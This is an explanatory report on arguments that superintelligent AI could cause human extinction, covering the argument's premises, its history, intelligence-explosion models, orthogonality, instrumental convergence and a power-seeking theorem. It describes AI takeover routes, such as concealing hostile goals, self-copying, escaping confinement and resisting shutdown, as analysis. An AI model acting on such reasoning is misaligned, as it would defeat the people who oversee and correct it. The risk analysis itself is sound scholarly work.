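# The risk of human extinction from superintelligent AI, and how public campaigns argue it

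## What does the extinction claim say, and where does it come from?

The extinction claim holds that superintelligent AI could kill every human being. *Superintelligence* means an AI system that greatly outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, including scientific research and persuasion. People who make the claim fear that developers will build such a system before they know how to control its goals, and that nobody could then stop it. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Other researchers think the claim rests on a misunderstanding of what intelligence is, or of how technology develops.

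The central technical problem in the dispute is *alignment*, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. A system that pursues other goals is *misaligned*. It may work very well towards something its makers did not want, and it need not hate anyone or malfunction in the ordinary sense.

### Extinction and its neighbours

Speakers on this subject use several words for very bad outcomes, and the words are not interchangeable.

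| Term | What happens | Is it permanent? |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Every human being dies | Yes |
| Disempowerment | Humanity survives but loses control over its future | Yes |
| Existential catastrophe | Extinction, or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects, including disempowerment | Yes |
| Global catastrophe | More than 10% of the world's people die within a few years (the usual threshold in forecasting studies) | Not necessarily |

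Disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe even if it killed nobody, though it would not then count as a global catastrophe. A war that killed a fifth of humanity would be a global catastrophe, but not an existential one if the survivors rebuilt. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed an estimated 3–6% of the world's population, which is below the 10% threshold for a global catastrophe.

The date in a forecast can depend on whether it refers to human extinction or to loss of control over AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes a sentence from a post by the AI safety researcher David Dalrymple, who puts extinction 10 to 20 years away and an irrecoverable loss of control 1 to 5 years away. Both figures describe the same expected course of events. Repeating the second as a forecast of extinction would move the earliest date from ten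 years away to one.

The same paper has a similar problem with its own terms. Amadori and colleagues, including Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, sort expert opinion on advanced AI into three camps and call one the "extinction doctrine". They concede that the label also covers people who expect civilisation to collapse or humanity to live in permanent subjection. They keep the name because, by their reading, extinction is the outcome this camp predicts most often, and because the others are about as grave and irreversible. The second reason is a judgement about how bad the outcomes are and doesn't indicate how many of these experts expect everyone to die.

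### The argument in five premises

People state the case in many ways, but a version that ends in extinction needs roughly five steps.

1. Developers can build a superintelligent AI system, perhaps soon.
2. Such a system may have goals that conflict with human survival.
3. Developers may fail to align it, or to stop in time.
4. It could overpower humanity.
5. The result would be extinction and not some lesser harm.

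As worded here, premises 1, 2 and 4 are mainly about what is possible: what kinds of machine can exist, what goals they could have, and what they would be able to do. Premises 3 and 5, and the words "perhaps soon" in premise 1, are about what is likely. Premise 3 is a prediction about people, particularly those in companies and governments under competitive pressure, and premise 5 is a prediction about what a system would do with power.

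The difference matters because showing that each step in the argument is possible shows only that extinction is possible. Someone can accept that a superintelligence *could* have hostile goals and *could* win a conflict, and still put the chance that it kills everyone at one in two or one in a million. To show that extinction is probable, a defender of the claim has to show that each step is likely, including that the superintelligence's goals would conflict with ours. A defender who says extinction is possible and a critic who says it is unlikely can therefore both be right.

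Premise 4 covers many ways of losing control to AI besides a robot army. Amadori and colleagues collect routes that range from a single system that cooperates at first and then suddenly seizes control, to a slow handover in which firms, armies and governments delegate more and more decisions because their rivals do. A system might also copy itself onto hardware it controls, or make itself so useful that nobody dares switch it off. The word "overpower" fits the slow handover only loosely, because people give up control themselves through a series of individually reasonable decisions.

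Premises 1 to 4 could be true without premise 5. An AI system that had taken control of the world might leave people alive, out of indifference or because it had some use for them. Humanity would still be disempowered, which would be an existential catastrophe. Someone can therefore worry about existential risk from AI without taking a position on premise 5, but a campaigner who tells the public that everyone will die needs premise 5 to be true.

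The other two camps in the same paper reject different premises. Members of the "dominance" camp accept that superintelligence may come soon and would be overwhelmingly powerful, but they reject premise 3 because they expect its operators to keep control of it and use it against rivals. Members of the "replacement" camp expect AI to take over much of people's work without overturning the existing economic and military order, which amounts to rejecting either the strong form of premise 1 or premise 4. Amadori and colleagues also write that virtually all experts who think superintelligence is feasible in the near term agree that an unaligned one would escape control. They selected the public statements in their survey, so "virtually all" is their impression, not a count. If it is roughly right, the main open question among people who accept premise 1 is whether anyone will solve alignment in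 time.

### From Turing to Bostrom

The idea is older than the AI industry, but not all of its early proponents predicted extinction. Alan Turing, the mathematician who laid much of the groundwork for computing, raised it in two talks for BBC radio in 1951. In one, he supposed that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and said that "we should have to expect the machines to take control", a thought he credited to Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872). In the other, he said that people might keep machines subservient, for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments, but that the species would still "feel greatly humbled". Turing put the danger within the next thousand years. He spoke of humiliation and loss of control but never of extinction, and scholars still disagree about how much of it he meant as a joke at the expense of intellectuals.

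I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes, supplied the mechanism. He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He said the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it is "docile enough" to explain to them how they can control it. Later writers often cut that condition from the quotation.

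That condition is an early form of the alignment problem, and Good expected the machine itself to solve it. He was hopeful about such machines at the time. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) opens: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." But in a biographical note submitted for an award in 1998, Good wrote that he now suspected "survival" should be replaced by "extinction", because international competition would keep people from preventing a takeover. The note is known through the writer James Barrat, who got it from Good's longtime assistant and quotes it at length in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. Good had changed his estimate of how people would behave, which is premise 3, but he gave no new argument about machines.

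The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the intelligence explosion its popular name, the Singularity. In a short piece in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, which the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction reproduces in its *Singularity* entry, he predicted: "We will soon create intelligences greater than our own." Human history would then reach "a kind of singularity", after which we could no longer understand the world. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge calls the piece "my first in-print fling at the Singularity". The passage is about the limits of prediction and does not predict any deaths.

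In *Technological Singularity*, written for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, Vinge (1993) said that "the physical extinction of the human race is one possibility" after the singularity. He thought it perhaps not the most frightening one, since people might also survive in the position that animals now hold relative to us. He argued that nobody could prevent the singularity or contain it. Automation brings such large economic and military advantages, he wrote, that a ban would only ensure someone else got there first. He also thought confinement would fail, because a mind running a million times faster than its guards would experience years in which to plan an escape for every few minutes they experienced. Nor did he expect built-in rules to work, because rules strict enough to be effective would make a machine less able than an unrestricted rival, and competition would favour the rival.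 The nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler disagreed about confinement and held that people could confine such machines and still examine their results safely.

These arguments support premises 3 and 4, and they have held up better than the forecasts that accompanied them. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built before 2000. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Good's missed date does not show that such a machine is impossible, but it is a reason to treat "soon" as the least supported part of the first premise when someone asserts it without evidence.

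Neither Good nor Vinge said much about why a machine would pursue harmful aims. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, supplied the missing argument for premise 2. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought two claims about goals to a wide audience. The *orthogonality thesis* is that high intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal. *Instrumental convergence* is the claim that very different goals give an agent the same intermediate aims, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. Bostrom added that a superintelligence whose goals conflicted with ours might hide the conflict until it was too late for anyone to act.

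In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, which Amadori and colleagues quote, Yudkowsky argued that a self-improving AI could gain ability so fast, by human standards, that plans which depend on people noticing and reacting would fail in the long run. A post on the economics site Econlib (2016) reproduces part of a numbered list of his premises. The third says that under scenarios "seeming more plausible than not, there's the possibility" of AIs gaining capability very rapidly. This wording mixes likelihood with possibility, so it is hard to tell how strong the claim is. The post's author accepted the second premise but rejected the third, siding with the economist Robin Hanson, who had debated Yudkowsky on that point. By 2025 Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares had dropped the hedge, at least in the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

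### How people argue it in public

Books and essays present the argument at its most careful. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), a study by three management scholars first posted in December 2025 and since revised, examines what people say in conversation. It covers nearly every episode from April 2018 to March 2026 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-form interview show on which many leading AI figures have appeared. Two language models extracted each guest's conclusions about AI and the premises behind them, including unstated ones, and a third model reconciled the results. Of the 1,943 conclusions, 209 concerned existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral.

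The most common pessimistic argument, which 12 speakers gave in 14 versions, begins with AI systems becoming vastly more capable than people and pursuing goals that are not aligned with human welfare. Whatever those goals are, the systems develop subgoals such as self-preservation and acquiring resources. Most possible sets of goals have no place for humans. A capable enough system therefore competes with humanity and overrides or displaces it, "causing extinction or catastrophic harm".

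This argument is shorter than the five-premise version. It assumes premise 1 and strengthens premise 2 from "may have goals that conflict" to a claim about most possible goals, which is Bostrom's reasoning in brief. It doesn't address the separate question of whether training picks goals at random from all possible ones. Premise 4 is reduced to the words "capable enough". Premise 5 becomes "extinction or catastrophic harm", so the speakers haven't committed to the claim that everyone would die.

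The leading chain omits premise 3, which concerns what developers and governments do and is the step that human choices affect most directly. Other pessimistic chains include it. Nine speakers argued that AI is advancing faster than safety work and regulation, and six argued that complacency and denial are delaying precautions. The 14 versions of the leading chain make up only about an eighth of the 115 pessimistic chains in the catalogue, so pessimists on the podcast agree more on the conclusion than on the argument for it.

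The optimists' replies are just as scattered. Koçak and colleagues group them under their own questions, but each premise has at least one reply aimed at it.

| Premise | A reply from optimistic guests | Chains | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Developers can build it, perhaps soon | Progress is narrow and gradual, and general intelligence may need new breakthroughs | 10 | 10 |
| 2. Its goals may conflict with survival | Drives to dominate come from evolution, and people design AI | 6 | 5 |
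| 3. Developers may fail to align it or stop | Oversight, laws and off-switches can keep AI under control | 4 | 4 |
| 4. It could overpower humanity | Rival AI systems would hold one another in check | 3 | 2 |
| 5. The result would be extinction | AI would still depend on human infrastructure, and some people would survive a collapse | 1 | 1 |

The counts measure how often guests gave each reply, not how good it was. Almost none of the guests on the optimistic side disputed the step from takeover to extinction (bottom row), perhaps because they thought they had already refuted the argument at a much earlier step.

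The study's main finding is that the two sides disagree disproportionately about cause and effect and about the future. Models compared 9,182 pairs of opposing chains, classified 82% as having conclusions that could not both be true, and traced each conflict to its root. Claims about cause and effect made up 40% of the root disagreements but only 29% of the premises, and forecasts made up 26% of the disagreements but 11% of the premises. Current facts accounted for a smaller share of the disagreements (19%) than of the premises (39%), as did values (11% and 17%). In one pairing, the computer scientists Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both treat extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether capability will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a catastrophic failure.

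This fits the structure of the argument, since most of its premises concern machines nobody has built yet. The evidence comes from the guests of one podcast, chosen by one host, and language models did the sorting. Two doctoral students checked a sample and accepted 196 of 200 extracted chains without reservation. In an earlier round, one or both were only partly satisfied with 11 of 109. The check covered the extraction of the chains, which is the easier half. Koçak and colleagues do not try to judge which side reasons better.

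### Misuse is a different argument

One of the most common optimistic arguments on the podcast, made by eight guests, is that AI systems are tools with no will of their own and that any threat to civilisation comes from what people do with them. The study classifies this view as optimistic because it rejects a threat from autonomous AI. Some pessimists also fear human actors. Seven expected a few states or companies to use AI for lasting authoritarian control, and three expected AI to help people who want to cause mass death.

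In a misuse scenario, the AI system does what its user asks. A terrorist group might use one to design a pathogen, or a government might use one to disable every rival's defences, which is the outcome the dominance camp has in mind. The argument for this risk replaces premises 2 and 3 with the premise that somebody with access wants the harm or will accept it. This report's five-step extinction argument can hold even if the developers mean well and the customers obey the law, provided that the system has goals its developers did not intend.

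The two dangers can occur together, for example if someone deliberately strips the safeguards from a powerful system and then loses control of it. But they need different remedies. Restricting who may use a powerful model reduces misuse but does nothing about a system whose own goals are the problem. Alignment, in the sense of making a system do what its user intends, addresses the system's goals but doesn't prevent misuse, because a perfectly aligned system would also help a user who intends a massacre.

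## Could AI become far more capable than people, and how quickly?

The first premise of the extinction argument is that developers can build a superintelligent AI system, perhaps soon. Good and Vinge had to argue for this almost from first principles. As of late 2026, there is considerable evidence for it, but most of it comes from software and mathematics, and a superintelligence would have to excel at far more.

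### Where AI stands in late 2026

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines a model's results on many benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) into one score. Epoch AI, the research group that compiles it, found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. These models work through a problem at length before they answer. Non-reasoning models gained 6 points a year. According to Globaia, which charts the index, Epoch sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. At 14 points a year, the best score rises by 20 points, the gap between those two models, about every 17 months.

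METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, according to the METR figures that Tadepalli (2026) uses in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's finding that the company's Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, which was near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks.

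The most famous results are in mathematics. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. As many as 10,000 AI agents had worked on it together. The mathematician Klainerman (2026) recounts in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* that OpenAI released hundreds more AI-generated manuscripts in October, including work on the Riemann hypothesis and two other Millennium Prize Problems. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

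AI research is the field to watch for signs of how quickly AI will progress. By Anthropic's own figures, AI completed 1% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26% in August (reported in Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*). Anthropic divided the work into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time it took, and rated how far AI had automated it. Tadepalli notes that the company published only the totals, so outsiders cannot check the individual ratings.

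OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research staff were using 3.1 workdays of AI agent time for every workday of human labour. This figure measures how long the agents worked, not how much research they produced. OpenAI also said that it had built an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and that it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People at OpenAI still set the priorities, and when agents succeeded at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of those successes needed at least one human intervention.

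The best outside check on such company figures is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, a small team reviewed internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The baseline period was March 2024 to October 2025, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

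The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative. Some acceleration is likely, but its size is uncertain, and readers have to accept part of the case without seeing the evidence.

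### The feedback loop, step by step

Good's idea of a machine that designs better machines has since become a fairly definite model. In this model, AI systems take over more of the work of AI research, which gives a company more research labour than its human staff can supply. The larger workforce finds better algorithms, training data and methods. These improvements produce a more capable system, or an equally capable one that needs less computing power. The company puts the new system to work on research almost immediately, so the next round starts with a larger or more capable workforce.

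Chips and data centres take years to build, so most researchers who model the loop hold hardware fixed and ask whether software improvements alone could sustain it.

Chan and colleagues, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, roughly estimate that OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers if AI systems reach expert level and cost no more to run than today's. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and a model uses about 500,000 tokens on a research task that would take a person a working day. If the figure for tokens per task is wrong by a factor of ten, the total could be as low as 2 million or as high as 200 million.

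Even so many researchers might not speed things up for long, since people find the easy improvements first. In the simplest model the outcome depends on one number, *r*: how many times the software level *A* doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. *A* can stand for the amount of research that a fixed stock of computers can do. If AI does all the research, the workforce is proportional to *A*, and the percentage growth rate of *A* is proportional to

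*A*^(1 − 1/*r*).

Each doubling of *A* takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before, but the workforce doing it is twice as large, so the doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 times as long.

If the first doubling takes 12 months and *r* is 1.5, the second takes 0.79 times as long, or 9.5 months, because it needs about 1.59 times as much research but has twice the workforce. Each later doubling takes 0.79 times as long as the one before. If *r* is 0.7, the second doubling needs 2.69 times as much research and takes 1.35 times as long as the first.

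| | *r* = 1.5 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2nd doubling | 9.5 months | 12 months | 16 months |
| 5th doubling | 4.8 months | 12 months | 39 months |
| 10th doubling | 1.5 months | 12 months | 174 months |
| First ten doublings together | 52 months | 120 months | 642 months |

With *r* at 1.5, the series 12 + 9.5 + 7.6 + … never exceeds about 58 months, however many doublings it includes. Taken literally, the model makes *A* infinite within five years. The philosopher Toby Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes this would really happen. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), he treats the infinity as a sign that the model must stop matching reality at some earlier point, though it could still describe a long, steep climb before then.

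The starting speed matters as much as *r*. Chan and colleagues use a slightly more general formula and assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, based on an estimate of recent software progress. They calculate that progress would be ten times as fast as today after about a year and a half. At that pace, what now takes a year would take five weeks. In the table above, with *r* at 1.5, the same tenfold increase takes 52 months. Both calculations assume that AI does all AI research from the first day and that nothing else slows progress.

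### How large is r?

Chan and colleagues used historical data to estimate *r* for three fields of AI research, and their central estimates are between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so two of the three include values below 1, at which the loop would fizzle out. The other published figures that Tadepalli collects include a central estimate of 0.83 for computer chess. Tadepalli's own estimate is 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. It is slightly above 1 because the efficiency of AI systems has recently grown slightly faster than the research staff of AI companies.

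Tadepalli also argues that an explosion requires AI systems both to become able to do a growing share of research tasks and to do each task with less computing power. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people hold back everything else. When AI systems take on more tasks without becoming more efficient, a fixed stock of computers is spread across more work, leaving less computing power for each task.

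The range of tasks seems to be growing fast enough. The central estimate is 3.45 and the threshold is 1, although the interval (0.60 to 8.22) again includes values below the threshold. Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of plausible inputs, and both conditions held in 49% of them. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a 49% probability of an explosion, because the figure depends on ranges chosen to span the published evidence. The rate of efficiency progress alone accounts for 45% of the uncertainty, and existing estimates of it differ by a factor of ten.

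The historical figures could be too high or too low. Computing power grew rapidly over the same years, and some apparent software progress may have depended on that growth. If so, *r* would be lower if computing power stayed constant. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, and including them would raise *r*.

METR's finding at Anthropic does not settle the question either, because progress can speed up for a while as AI does a growing share of the work, even if the loop could not sustain itself. Chan and colleagues think the gains from automation have not yet reached the level that would trigger an explosion but are probably approaching it.

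### Diminishing returns, computers and time

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argued that the hypothesis's defenders had assumed sustained growth in machine intelligence without supporting the assumption. He thought such a strong claim needed strong evidence, and that what we know about research points the other way: good ideas become harder to find, a single slow step can hold up a whole process, and physical resources run out. He added that capability has tended to grow far more slowly than the resources behind it. For example, exponential growth in computing power brought only steady gains in chess ratings.

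*r* measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. An explosion could happen despite diminishing returns, but it requires the workforce to grow faster than the difficulty. At *r* = 1.5, for example, each doubling still takes 59% more research than the last. Whether the workforce would grow fast enough is an empirical question, and central estimates of *r* between 0.8 and 1.9, with such wide intervals, are not the strong evidence that Thorstad asked for.

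His point about chess is weaker because, as Ord explains, a chess rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, so the same progress is linear in rating points and exponential in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. General measures of AI show the same effect, with the Epoch index rising in a straight line since late 2024 while METR's time horizon has kept doubling.

Computing power is a more specific obstacle. AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and a million automated researchers sharing one set of computers might spend most of their time waiting for results. The research organisation Forethought sets out an economic version of this objection in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* If researchers and computers are poor substitutes for each other, under one standard formula even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers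 would speed up software progress only about 30 times. That would rule out endless acceleration, but a year's progress at the current pace would take about 12 days.

Other assumptions reduce *r* more. If a 1% larger workforce raises research output by only a third of a percent when computing power is fixed, the effective value of *r* is a third of the estimate. Figures between 1.2 and 1.9 then fall to between 0.4 and 0.63.

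One reply, in another Forethought paper, is that better algorithms have historically also reduced the computing power that experiments need. Chan and colleagues point out that this does not remove the bottleneck by itself, because the same algorithms make the largest training runs more powerful. If a useful experiment has to keep pace with those runs, it needs as much computing power as before. From the limited data available, they conclude that a software explosion would be impossible if experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest runs. But researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, and nobody knows how far AI systems could extend that.

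Experiments and training also take time, and a frontier training run can last three months or more. Ord calls the time one trip round the feedback loop takes its *generation time*. He proves that, however much each trip adds, *A* cannot become infinite by a fixed date unless the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. In the worked example with *r* at 1.5, the seventh doubling takes three months. To stay on the curve after that, developers would have to shorten the loop or get more than one doubling from each trip.

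Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. He thinks it more likely that progress will speed up as machines take over the research, continue at a fast but steady exponential rate, and eventually level off. This could still take AI far past human ability within a few years, depending on where progress levelled off.

Discoveries about the physical world take longer because they depend on physical tests. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) simulated agents that search for useful discoveries by running tests, each of which takes a fixed time however capable the agent is. Even an agent that always chose the best available test needed 902 units of time in the physical setting, against 9.4 in the digital one. Most of this gap follows from Luuk's choice to make physical tests take 100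 times as long, so the simulation illustrates the argument but does not measure anything real. Luuk accepts that purely digital fields are an exception, and AI research is largely digital. The limit therefore applies more to what a superintelligence could do in chemistry or engineering than to whether developers could build one.

### Is intelligence one quantity?

The growth models treat *A* as something that can double, but Klainerman doubts that intelligence is like that. Klainerman argues that standard measures leave out the ability to choose worthwhile goals, question the terms of a problem and invent new concepts. Today's AI systems improve against objectives that people give them, and it is hard to say what objective would have led from Newton's mechanics to general relativity. Klainerman accepts that many of the recent AI proofs are correct but denies that they show an ability to create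 theories or to sustain self-improvement without people. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* similarly argues that benchmark gains look more like improvement at many separate tasks than like one intelligence rising rapidly.

This objection is partly right. Ord agrees that there is no accepted scale of intelligence, and notes that in many models *A* stands for efficiency, which avoids the problem. Those models describe how many AI workers a company can run, not how clever each one is. Tadepalli objects that such a model implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of the original GPT models. An explosion in the number of competent AI researchers might therefore stall before it produced a brilliant one.

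METR's time horizon has a similar weakness. Ord notes that an infinite horizon would mean only that a system did the kinds of tasks in METR's test with perfect reliability. The system could still be poor at learning from a few examples or at original work.

But the first premise does not need a single scale, because superintelligence is defined by tasks. A system would qualify if it beat the best humans at nearly all of them, whether or not one underlying ability explained its success. Klainerman's argument then becomes a prediction that some important tasks, such as forming new concepts, will remain beyond AI. OpenAI's records fit this prediction so far, since high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of what its agents write. But the records are weak evidence about the next decade, because the division of labour at AI companies changed so much in the first eight months of 2026.

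### Does the extinction argument need an explosion?

Premise 1 would be true even if developers reached superintelligence in 2060 through decades of steady work. If *r* is below 1, software improvements cannot keep accelerating progress on fixed hardware, but progress can still continue, and in practice companies keep adding computers and staff. The rise of 14 index points a year happened without a self-sustaining explosion.

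A ceiling on AI capability below the superhuman level would refute the premise. Ord lists several possible ceilings, including the limits of neural networks, the limits of silicon chips and a lack of training data on matters that people rarely put into words. By contrast, researchers at Forethought assume that once AI can do all AI research, efficiency could improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude before reaching effective limits. They equate this with 6 to 16 years of progress at recent rates. This range is an assumed input to their model, so it cannot rule out an earlier ceiling.

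The claim that AI could soon become far more capable than people is much better supported than it was when Good and Vinge wrote. If METR's time horizon keeps doubling about every three months, as Chan and colleagues say it has since 2024, then by mid-2028 AI systems will complete research projects that take people several months. This is a tentative extrapolation from tasks that can be set and marked in a test, and a system that could do such projects would not necessarily be superintelligent.

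Speed matters more to the later premises. A rapid explosion would leave developers and governments less time to make a system safe or to stop, which is the subject of premise 3. Ord adds that larger jumps between successive models would remove the chance to learn from harm done by systems of intermediate ability. An explosion would also widen a leading system's advantage over rivals a few months behind. This bears on premise 4, although being more intelligent than everyone else is not the same as having power over them. If superintelligence arrived slowly, people would have more warning and more chances to correct mistakes, but the slower pace would not by itself make the system's goals safer.

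## Why would a superintelligent AI act against human survival?

The second premise is that a superintelligent AI may have goals that conflict with human survival. Evidence about capability can't settle this, since a more capable system could just be more helpful. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) makes the usual case for the premise with two claims. The orthogonality thesis is that high intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals have reason to seek the same things, including resources that people need. Neither claim establishes which goals developers will actually produce in an AI, so the argument also needs an account of how training shapes those goals.

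### Would intelligence bring good goals with it?

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is the claim that intelligence can serve almost any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A system could be brilliant and care only about calculating digits of pi or maximising the number of paperclips. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. For example, a very simple system might be unable to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

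*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people defend the orthogonality thesis as a claim about what is possible, then use it as if it made hostile AI likely. The criticism is fair, because the thesis implies that intelligence doesn't guarantee kindness but doesn't establish how likely a machine is to be unkind. Bostrom did add that an AI with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, would be easier to build than one with human-like values. That was a reasonable guess if programmers had to write the goal themselves, but developers don't build today's leading systems that way.

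Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the standard case uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that a superintelligence would escape human control refers to *general* intelligence, which covers everything human minds can do and more, while orthogonality refers to *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. A generally intelligent agent could reflect on its goals, as people do, and revise them on ethical grounds. An agent with only instrumental intelligence might never threaten anyone, just as a chess program can beat every human player without any information about the world beyond the board. They conclude that the argument fails on either reading, though badly designed or badly used AI could still do great damage.

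Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A superintelligent paperclip maximiser could think about ethics as well as anyone, and could ask itself whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. But it would judge "better" only by which choice leads to more paperclips, so in most situations it would keep the goal it has. Häggström gives blackmail as an exception. The maximiser would change its goal if a stronger AI threatened to destroy every paperclip if it refused and promised a huge number of them if it agreed.

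This answers the charge of ambiguity, because an agent can understand an ethical argument without being moved by it. Häggström leaves open whether there are objective moral truths that would move any agent able to grasp them. Bostrom argues that even if such truths exist, an agent could be superb at planning and still lack whatever faculty responds to them.

The reply is weaker for an agent without one clear final goal. Häggström thinks people change their aims partly because they don't know what their final goals are, if they have any. A system trained on a wide range of human writing and tasks might be like us in this respect. If so, its goals might shift as it reflected on them, and we can't tell from either side's argument in which direction.

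### The same means to different ends

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems would have "basic drives", which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom calls his version of this idea instrumental convergence. He argues that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, because these improve an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations. He lists five such aims and discusses exceptions to each.

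| Intermediate aim | Why it helps with most goals | When it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in operation | An agent that still exists can keep working towards its goal | An exact copy could carry on instead |
| Keeping its final goal | An agent with a new goal would work for something else | Others would reward it for changing |
| Becoming more intelligent | It would make better decisions | It can rely on expert advice |
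| Improving technology | It would get more from the same inputs | Development costs more than it brings in |
| Gaining resources | Matter and energy can serve almost any project | Rivals already hold them |

An AI would not need malice to act against human survival. A system whose only goal was to calculate digits of pi would have reasons to turn matter and energy into computers and to remove anything that might stop it. Both reasons could apply to people, who are made of usable matter and might switch the system off. Yudkowsky's well-known version is that the AI neither loves nor hates people, but has other uses for their atoms. Such a system would cooperate with people for as long as cooperation produced more digits, so its good behaviour while it was weak would be poor evidence of what it would do once it was strong.

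Yann LeCun thinks this view projects human psychology onto machines. He believes people want to dominate one another because they evolved as social animals, and that a machine will have no such drive unless somebody builds it in.

Bostrom's paper contains a reply. People have no drive to fill in tax returns, but most do it because failing to would get in the way of other things they want. A machine could seek power for the same reason. LeCun's point still narrows the argument, because a machine with no drive for power would seek it only when the benefit to its other goals outweighed the drawbacks. The argument then depends on how often that is the case.

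### A theorem about staying switched on

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to answer that question mathematically. They model an environment as a finite set of states, each with a reward, in which an agent always acts to collect as much reward as possible. They then ask which actions would be best under most ways of assigning rewards to states.

In a toy example, an agent can let its operators switch it off, which leads to one permanent end state, or stay on and choose among three others. Only the end state matters. Since we know nothing about what the agent values, we draw the values of the four states independently from one continuous distribution. Each state is then equally likely to have the highest value, so staying on is best three times in four. With *n* other states, staying on is best with probability *n*/(*n* + 1), which is about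 91% for ten other states and 99% for a hundred.

The argument also works without random draws. Any four different values can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. The "off" state gets the highest value in 6 of these, and another state gets it in the other 18. Turner and colleagues' proof relies on rearrangements of this kind. Roughly, if the outcomes available from one action include a relabelled copy of those available from another, the first action is best under at least as many rearrangements as the second.

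Turner and colleagues define power as the reward an agent could obtain from a given position by acting optimally, averaged over the goals it might have. In the toy case, if each outcome's value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average is 0.5 for being off and 0.75 for being able to choose among three outcomes, so staying on counts as seeking power. Turner and colleagues answer the objection that such worries treat machines as human by pointing out that the calculation does not involve fear of death or ambition.

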